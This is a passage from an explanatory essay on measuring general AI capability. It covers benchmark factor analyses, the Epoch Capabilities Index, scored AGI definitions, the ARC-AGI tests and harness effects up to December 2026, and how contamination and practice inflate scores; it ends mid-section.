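An experiment by Kearns gives clearer evidence of a common element. Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of its scores from abilities estimated using the models' results on the other 18 tasks. On all 19 tasks, these predictions had a smaller average error than predictions from model size alone. Their overall error was also smaller than that of an earlier method that summarises scores differently, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A model's scores on other tasks therefore contain information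 that its size doesn't, though it's unclear which method extracts it best. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so some of that information may reflect how well models handle that format.

There is less evidence about unusual tasks. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it keeps secret, although developers probably didn't train them on it. On MirrorCode, a test of building large programs from scratch, models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results count against the idea that developers must train models separately for every skill. But rarely used programming languages still resemble common ones, and outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

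Size and date alone don't explain the correlations. The scores by themselves can't show how much of the rest comes from a common ability and how much from developers' work in many domains.

### What remains after the first dimension

If benchmarks measured only one ability, removing its effect from the scores should leave only noise. Epoch AI tested this with principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation, and all its listed weights were positive. A second was borderline significant when compared with random data, and the rest looked like noise.

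The borderline component gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Claude's high scores mean that it was better at agentic tasks and worse at mathematics than its general level would predict, not that it was bad at mathematics.

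Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The analysis estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the data look more orderly than they are.

Other studies found similar signs of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Google's Gemini models beat theirs on GeoBench, which uses images. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two dimensions captured most of the structure in an 84-by-133 table of public scores. These were enough to predict many missing scores from a few known ones, but the predictions were unreliable for models whose strengths and weaknesses were unlike any other model's. *A Latent Variable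 Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different skills benefit from different ways of using computing power, which would be surprising if there were only one ability.

Krakauer argues that AI is becoming less one-dimensional. On four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024. Models that reason at length before answering arrived in this later period. The later group contains only four models, though, so the drop could easily be due to which models happened to have complete scores.

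Krakauer also reports that removing the general factor leaves an average correlation of −0.24 among five benchmarks, and interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath general intelligence. But when five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, subtracting it leaves remainders that must roughly cancel out, so their average correlation will be about −1/4 whatever the models can do. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, so they may draw on something that the other three tests use less.

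The number of factors researchers find also depends on which tests and models they sample. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while work by David Ilić found only one. Researchers are more likely to find a single factor if they pick similar tests, or models that span many years.

### Scoring separate abilities instead

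Another approach is to decide in advance which abilities matter and test each of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

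Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, so 100 points would mean AGI. They gave GPT-4, from 2023, a total of 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, a total of 57:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
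| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The profile shows gaps that a single index would hide. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero in storing new long-term memories, meaning learning from recent experience and retaining it. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers work around such gaps, for instance by giving a model a very long text to consult in place of a memory. They think these workarounds can make a model seem more general than it is, since they become expensive to run and unreliable when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. A user might reply that a workaround is good enough if it does the job. Whether it does depends on the task, so both sides could test their views on long projects.

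The total score is easier to criticize than the profile of separate ability scores. The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and so is the division into ten abilities. If we merged general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one ability and averaged the resulting eight, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47%.

Adding up points also lets high scores in some areas make up for total failure in others. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a system can't be general if it fails completely at something essential. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise low scores increasingly heavily, then averages the results. On this measure, GPT-5 drops to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%.

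Fourati's objection is sound, but the replacement is also partly arbitrary. The geometric mean, one member of the family, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati therefore substitutes a tiny positive number for each zero. Without this substitution, GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 16% on the geometric mean. A number a thousand times larger, but still tiny, would roughly double its score. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy, which is to publish the whole profile with the total. They warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

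*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the doubt, which also applies to the profile, that tests validated on people may not measure the same thing when adapted for machines. A person who repeats a list of digits is using a limited working memory, whereas a language model may have the digits in its input. The paper also raises the question of whether results are comparable when models have different tools, memory systems and prompts. These concerns about construct validity also apply to ordinary benchmarks, and the long history of human intelligence testing doesn't remove them.

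### What a factor can't show about one model

A general factor describes differences among models, so it doesn't show that any one of them has a single general ability. Similarly, a factor analysis of laptop reviews would probably find a strong "general quality" factor, because newer and more expensive laptops tend to have better screens, faster processors and longer-lasting batteries. But no single component in a laptop produces all three.

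Krakauer makes this distinction for human intelligence. "Psychometric g" is the statistical pattern, which is well established. "Psychological g" would be a real capacity that causes the pattern, but several theories explain the pattern without one. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, so any two tests overlap by chance. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test score is the sum of a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, although no skill is general. Other theories hold that abilities help one another to develop, or that many tests depend on the same few processes.

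Thomson's idea fits language models quite well. Mathematics and law questions both require a model to read carefully, keep track of conditions and answer in the right format. A developer who improved these small skills would raise scores on both tests. To find out whether a single mechanism is responsible, researchers would have to intervene inside a model, for example by disabling some circuits and checking which abilities fail together.

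The general factor also doesn't reflect abilities on which the tested models don't differ. If no model can learn from playing a game repeatedly, for example, they all score about the same on that ability, and there is no variation to correlate with other scores. The general factor could then be very strong even though every model lacked an ability that almost all people have.

The ECI also omits abilities that none of its benchmarks test. Epoch AI chooses benchmarks that are diverse, widely used and economically valuable, and cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Safety is another gap, since even refusal benchmarks often rank models differently from one another. A high ECI is good evidence that a model will do well on a new benchmark similar to existing ones, but little evidence about whether it will accept correction or recognise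 when a task is beyond its abilities.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She says that general intelligence doesn't exist, in people or machines, and that some abilities work against each other. Young children's minds change rapidly, which lets them learn fast and flexibly but also makes them poor long-term planners. Strong positive correlations among benchmarks show that trade-offs have been weak among the abilities developers test, since models have improved at most of them together. But the correlations don't refute Gopnik, because the benchmarks may all reward abilities from the same side of such a trade-off.

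### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

Some critics reject the idea of measuring an amount of intelligence. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, relies on a 1997 argument by the psychologist Joel Michell. For an attribute to be a quantity, its amounts must have an order and add together, as lengths do when two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Michell complained that psychologists started assigning numbers to intelligence without first establishing that it has this structure.

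An IQ score ranks a person against other people. It has no zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Brock compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz, corundum and diamond are at 8, 9 and 10 on that scale, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

The ECI is open to the same objection. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, ten more points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. On the invented easy test that factor is 2.7, so going from 140 to 150 raises the odds from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1. But someone could stretch the top half of the scale, redraw the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The spacing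 between models therefore comes largely from the choice of curve, though the data do support their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about IQ, where going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase as going from 85 to 100.

The serious reply, according to Brock, is Spearman's finding that scores on very different tests rise together. This naturally suggests that people, or models, have more or less of some general ability. It supports ranking them by that ability, but doesn't establish that amounts of it can be added together.

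A better reply is that many claims about intelligence don't depend on its being a quantity. People used thermometers productively long before physicists found a temperature scale with a true zero. Even if capability has no natural unit, researchers can relate a ranking to something that has one, such as time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Hours have a true zero and can be added, so it is clear what it means for a model to complete tasks that take people twice as long, even if it isn't clear what it would mean for the model to be twice as intelligent.

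Brock's objection is therefore strong against some popular claims but weak against others. OpenAI's Sam Altman has written about the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence", which assumes a scale with equal steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and extrapolated the trend to AGI. Anyone making either claim has to defend the scale. Saying that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 requires no such defence, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so any sensible set of weights would put it ahead. Superintelligence is a harder case because a system must far exceed the best humans to qualify. An index score can't show how far is enough, so anyone who uses the term has to say what the system could do that the best humans can't.

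## What did the ARC-AGI tests show as AI mastered them?

Most of the benchmarks behind these indexes test knowledge or skill in a particular subject. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a test meant to measure general intelligence. It grew into the ARC-AGI series. AI systems have now mastered the first three versions, the third within about six months of its launch.

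### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet introduced the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence. Developers can make a program that beats everyone at Go by writing expert knowledge into it or training it on millions of games, but the program may still be unable to learn anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two people with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five rounds and the other after five hundred. The first is more intelligent in this sense.

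Nobody can calculate this efficiency exactly for a real system, because there is no practical unit for prior knowledge. The test is instead designed to keep knowledge and experience roughly equal for everyone who takes it. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. (Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the organisation, usually called ARC Prize, to run the series.) Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so a solver shouldn't be able to rely on having practised that rule.

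An ARC-AGI puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Solvers get two attempts at each test grid (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*).

Here is an invented puzzle on five-by-five grids. In the first example, a grey bar fills the bottom row and a blue cell is in the top row. In the output, the blue cell has moved straight down and rests on the bar. The second example has a red cell some way above a yellow one, and in the output the yellow cell rests on the bar and the red cell rests on the yellow one. In the third example, the bar fills the left column, and a green cell has moved left until it touches the bar. The rule must be that cells move towards the bar until something stops them, although the first two examples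 would also fit a rule that cells fall. In the test grid, the bar fills the top row, and one column has a blue cell in the third row and a red cell in the fifth. The correct output has the blue cell in the second row and the red cell in the third.

Most people would solve this puzzle quickly by treating the cells as objects and dropping their first guess when the third example contradicted it. A program that had only learned to make cells fall would get it wrong. Real puzzles are usually harder. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, the original set, and about 300 seconds for one from its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

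### From 5% to saturation

The program that won the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Making language models larger hardly helped. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which retrains a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers.

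In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet said o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could.

OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but the foundation hadn't tested a version without this training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped. The extra computing also fits poorly with a test of efficiency, although Chollet's definition is about how much practice a system needs, not how much electricity it uses.

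The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles often require the solver to apply several rules in sequence or treat shapes as symbols. To check that the puzzles were solvable, the foundation tried them on more than 400 untrained people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and that the best score was 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. The winning team, from NVIDIA, had trained a small model on synthetic puzzles and retrained it during the test.

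ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to revise it, and repeats. The solution is often a short program that transforms the grid. On the invented puzzle, a program that makes cells fall would pass two examples and fail the third, so the system would rewrite it. But Nguyen and Trinh point out that a program can reproduce every example and still be wrong on the test grid, as this one would be if the third example were missing.

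By the end of March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had described both sets of puzzles as effectively saturated, largely because of this kind of software around the models.

### Signs that models had practised

The foundation believes that practice accounts for some of this success. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. The model had almost certainly encountered ARC material in training.

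The public puzzles and their colour code are on the web, so this doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden ones. The foundation is mainly concerned that a developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-like puzzles, then train on the reasoning behind the solutions that pass an automatic check. After millions of such puzzles, the model would be familiar with the types of puzzle in the hidden set, even though each one would still be new to it. The foundation thinks that something like this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". The colour code is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but weak evidence that it had practised on that scale.

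Training on synthetic puzzles that resemble ARC tasks doesn't always help, either. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 such puzzles from 12,000 rules and used them to train a small model that the NVIDIA team had released. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the model's average score from 29.0% to 31.7%, but no version trained with the synthetic puzzles did better. The synthetic puzzles may not have been similar enough to real ARC tasks. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in ARC's public evaluation set. NVIDIA had also already trained the model on millions of samples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles in that earlier training had helped.

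### Small networks that solve only grids

Small specialised networks make it even harder to infer general ability from an ARC score. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. This network has 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading language model's, and improves its answer by running it through the same few layers many times. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% for a revised version.

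Others have done similar things with very little computing power. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that uses no neural network and instead searches for short rules that explain the examples. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, taking 30 seconds of processor time on each.

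A network trained only on ARC grids can't answer a question in English or summarise a letter. GPT-4o could do both and write working code, but it scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, about a ninth of the network's score. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different sets of puzzles, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Ranking the two by ARC score would put the network far above GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o could do far more tasks.

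What an ARC score shows about general ability therefore depends on how developers built the system. A model that solves grid puzzles nobody prepared it for has probably coped with something unfamiliar, but the same score from a network trained on nothing else shows only that the network learned grid puzzles. Outsiders can't check which description is closer to the truth for a commercial model.

These small networks learn efficiently but only within a very narrow range, while Chollet's definition requires efficient learning across a range of tasks. A defender of the definition could still call their efficiency impressive, because they learn from about a thousand puzzles and variations on them. Vakde works on ARC because of this focus on learning from few examples, which Vakde considers the most important problem in AI.

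### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The foundation published 25 of them, keeps 55 for testing commercial models, and reserves another 55 for its competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. In an invented example, a player presses a key, sees a small square move, and guesses that the key controls the square. After exploring, it finds that touching one shape changes the colour of another, and that the level ends when two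 colours match. The next level keeps these rules and adds a moving obstacle. The player has to explore, learn how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count. The paper gives the score for level *l* as

S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)²

where h_l is the number of actions in the human baseline and a_l is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also notes, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The printed formula doesn't quite match the paper's own explanation. It would allow a level score of 132%, the square of 1.15, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.

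Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the AI completes the first k, the game score is

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + … + n) )

with a score of zero for every unfinished level. The first term stops an AI from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. Suppose an AI completes four levels of a five-level game, matching the human baseline on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the next two. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%, although it finished most of the game. The overall result is the average across all the games.

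ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, which made it too sensitive to one lucky run. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, which together added only about half a percentage point to the scores. The April version of the paper calls the new baseline the "upper median", so if four people finish a level, the third-best sets the standard. The foundation's September report on GPT-6 Astra also compares the model with the median player, which is essentially the same standard the score uses.

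This is the median among people who completed the level, though, and many didn't. Across the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human figure means at least two people beat each game. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The gap at launch was still very large, but an AI that scores 100% has done much better than a typical person who tries these games.

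Counting actions also measures only part of intelligence as Chollet defines it. The count shows how much experience a player needs within a game, but not what the player learned beforehand. Many adults have played video games, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about them. Nobody knows how to adjust the score for that difference in prior experience.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

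At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by those models' immediate successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both stayed below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%.

The low score for GPT-5.6 Sol puzzled OpenAI, because the model had already finished a Pokémon game and solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the harness. After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had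 to work out the game again at every turn, using less and less of the record.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but its explanation is convincing, since the people in the foundation's study didn't have to forget their plans after every move. The 38.3% came from the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones on which Opus 5 broke the record, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, although some headlines said it was.

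Chollet largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if all of a provider's customers can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction in long games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores on the hidden games, by how much reasoning the tester allowed:

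| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, even the lowest score is nearly 97%, so Astra could clearly learn the games. Most of its lost points in the Standard harness must come from having to rebuild its understanding from its own notes. Extra reasoning helps a lot in that harness, probably because the model has more to reconstruct at each turn.

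The Standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, and it tests whether a model can take good notes. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness, which is reasonable because good note-taking is a real ability. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since it lets the model keep its earlier reasoning.

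### How much credit belongs to the harness?

Some harnesses do far more than preserve a model's memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. With two Claude models, the system scored 99% on the public games. Part of that score came from using a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

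High scores on the public games are weak evidence of general ability. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

The foundation also tested whether harnesses developed on a few games work on others. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran them on the rest of the public set. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% either way. Neither game was among the original three, so the Duke harness helped on one unfamiliar game but not the other. The paper concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but these results support a narrower conclusion, that gains on unfamiliar games are unpredictable.

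The harness matters for the grid puzzles too. Nguyen and Trinh raised one open model from 26.8% to 44.0% on ARC-AGI-2 under the competition's time limit, and most of the gain came from how they ran the model rather than from extra training. With another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they reached 56.7%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used the same model and scored 87.2% in the same competition. In that system, several agents write and test programs separately, and another component then inspects and revises their answers. Frieder also trained the model further, so the 30-point difference can't be attributed to the harness alone.

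A score from an elaborate harness measures the model and the harness together, which is the right measure for a company that plans to use both. Someone who wants to know how general the model is also needs to know how much of the problem-solving the harness's designers had already done.

### A prediction that failed

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the designers had expected people to keep an advantage in action efficiency, because they thought even an AI that could finish the games would need much more trial and error.

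ARC Prize reports that the prediction still holds for brute-force methods, but that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it invented for the games. In one game it recorded the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", referring to mechanisms by their colour numbers. In a separate test that let it run code, it built tools for a maze game, first to find routes, then to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols.

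Astra was much more expensive than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817, about $340 per game if it covered each of the 55 hidden games once. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only actions.

The result also challenges the foundation's broader claim, which it still made in its April paper, that reasoning models work well only in domains where they have plenty of background knowledge and exact feedback on their answers. A game with unknown rules and an unstated goal seems to offer little of either. The claim could still be true if developers had trained their models on many similar games, as the foundation believes they did with grid puzzles. They had nearly six months after the launch to do so, and the foundation can't inspect OpenAI's training data.

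Practice may well explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. The hidden games have mostly different mechanics from the public ones, and Astra had to discover each game's rules to finish it in so few moves. Frieder's system, whose design anyone can examine, scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. It ran offline on a single graphics card and relied on files in which it recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. Its underlying language model might have practised on other games, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

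The foundation was more accurate in predicting, in the April paper, that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would move into companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had earlier. By September, the memory features that OpenAI already offered its customers were enough for a nearly perfect score.

### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize's 2026 competition had stricter conditions than its tests of commercial models. Entrants had to publish their code, and their systems had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't use models such as GPT or Claude.

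The results were announced on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a threshold no team had reached in the two previous years. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test. Faisal also mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard. It is many thousands of times smaller than the leading models but scored higher than the previous year's winner, though on a different set of hidden puzzles.

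The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first commercial model to score 100% with the Provider Adapter, but it scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads commercial models with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. These scores therefore depend more on the harness than on which leading company's model is tested.

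### Moving goalposts, or looking for the remaining gap?

The foundation doesn't regard mastery of ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games are also short, with half of the human attempts lasting less than 7.4 minutes, so they can't show whether an AI could learn a trade over several months.

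Critics can reasonably complain that the foundation treats AI's failures and successes differently. When it published its human data in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If AI's poor action efficiency proved that AGI hadn't arrived, it seems inconsistent to treat excellent efficiency as only another milestone. Each new version also lets the foundation announce a new gap soon after AI closed the old one.

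The foundation points out that it expressed these reservations before Astra's success. Its paper described the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target that would require new versions, and at the launch the foundation warned that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI. It had also previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when the best competition systems were still far from solving ARC-AGI-2.

There is also a logical reason for the difference. If AGI means being able to learn anything a person can, one task that ordinary people learn easily and AI can't is enough to show that AI hasn't reached it, but success on any one task isn't enough to show that it has. When o3's results came out, Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 mastered it, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted about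 six months before Astra did. This shorter interval is substantial evidence that such tasks are becoming harder to find, although no single score can show that AGI has arrived.

The charge of moving goalposts would be stronger if the foundation stopped using tasks that ordinary people find easy. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that the new test will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Untrained people could learn most ARC-AGI-3 games within twenty minutes, but few could produce an important new idea in that time. If the new tasks are also hard for most people, a low AI score will no longer show a gap between AI and ordinary human learning. The foundation would then need a different human baseline, such as working scientists or inventors.

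## How can scores overstate or understate ability?

A benchmark score reflects a model's ability, but also whatever helps or hinders the model on that test. Leaked questions, practice and selective reporting raise scores. ARC Prize suspected that practice was behind scores on its own benchmark, and people could suspect the same of almost any other. Wrong answer keys, clumsy testing and impossible questions mostly lower scores.

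### Goodhart's law in numbers

Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a score is the sum of a model's ability and a separate gain specific to the test, which might come from practising similar questions. Across many models, ability and gain are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best estimate of a model's ability is then

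expected ability = score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(gain))

For a model that scores 4 points above average, this gives 4 × 1/2 = 2 points from ability. The other 2 points probably come from the test-specific gain, because the highest-scoring models tend to have both high ability and a large gain.

Now suppose the test becomes famous, and some developers train hard for it while others ignore it. The variance of the gain rises to 3, so the same score of 4 on the same questions now implies an ability of only 4 × 1/4 = 1.

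In the second case, a high score is still evidence of ability, but it is weaker. The ranking becomes less reliable because developers prepare to different degrees. If practice added 3 points to every model's score, all the scores would be too high, but the ranking would stay the same.

Similarly, Fodor (2025) notes in *Line Goes Up?* that coaching people raises their scores on parts of an IQ test but makes those scores worse predictors of how they will do on other tasks.

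### Contamination

The simplest way a model can score higher without being more able is to have seen the questions before. Fodor cites SciEval, a science benchmark that generates some of its questions afresh. GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the physics questions from public sources, but only 26% of the newly generated ones. The new questions may also have been harder, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole difference.

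*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest than on the 2024 edition, whereas human contestants did better. The models had less chance to see the 2025 problems in training, so prior exposure may have raised their 2024 scores. The comparison doesn't prove this, because problems that are easier for people aren't always easier for models.

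Developers can search their training data for test questions, but a search for matching text misses paraphrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) adds that test material can also arrive indirectly, through datasets that others derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore checked for exact overlaps, near-duplicates and similar meanings when it compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. That comparison involves about five million pairs, even though the training set is tiny compared with the web text a language model learns from.

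### Training on the kind of task tested

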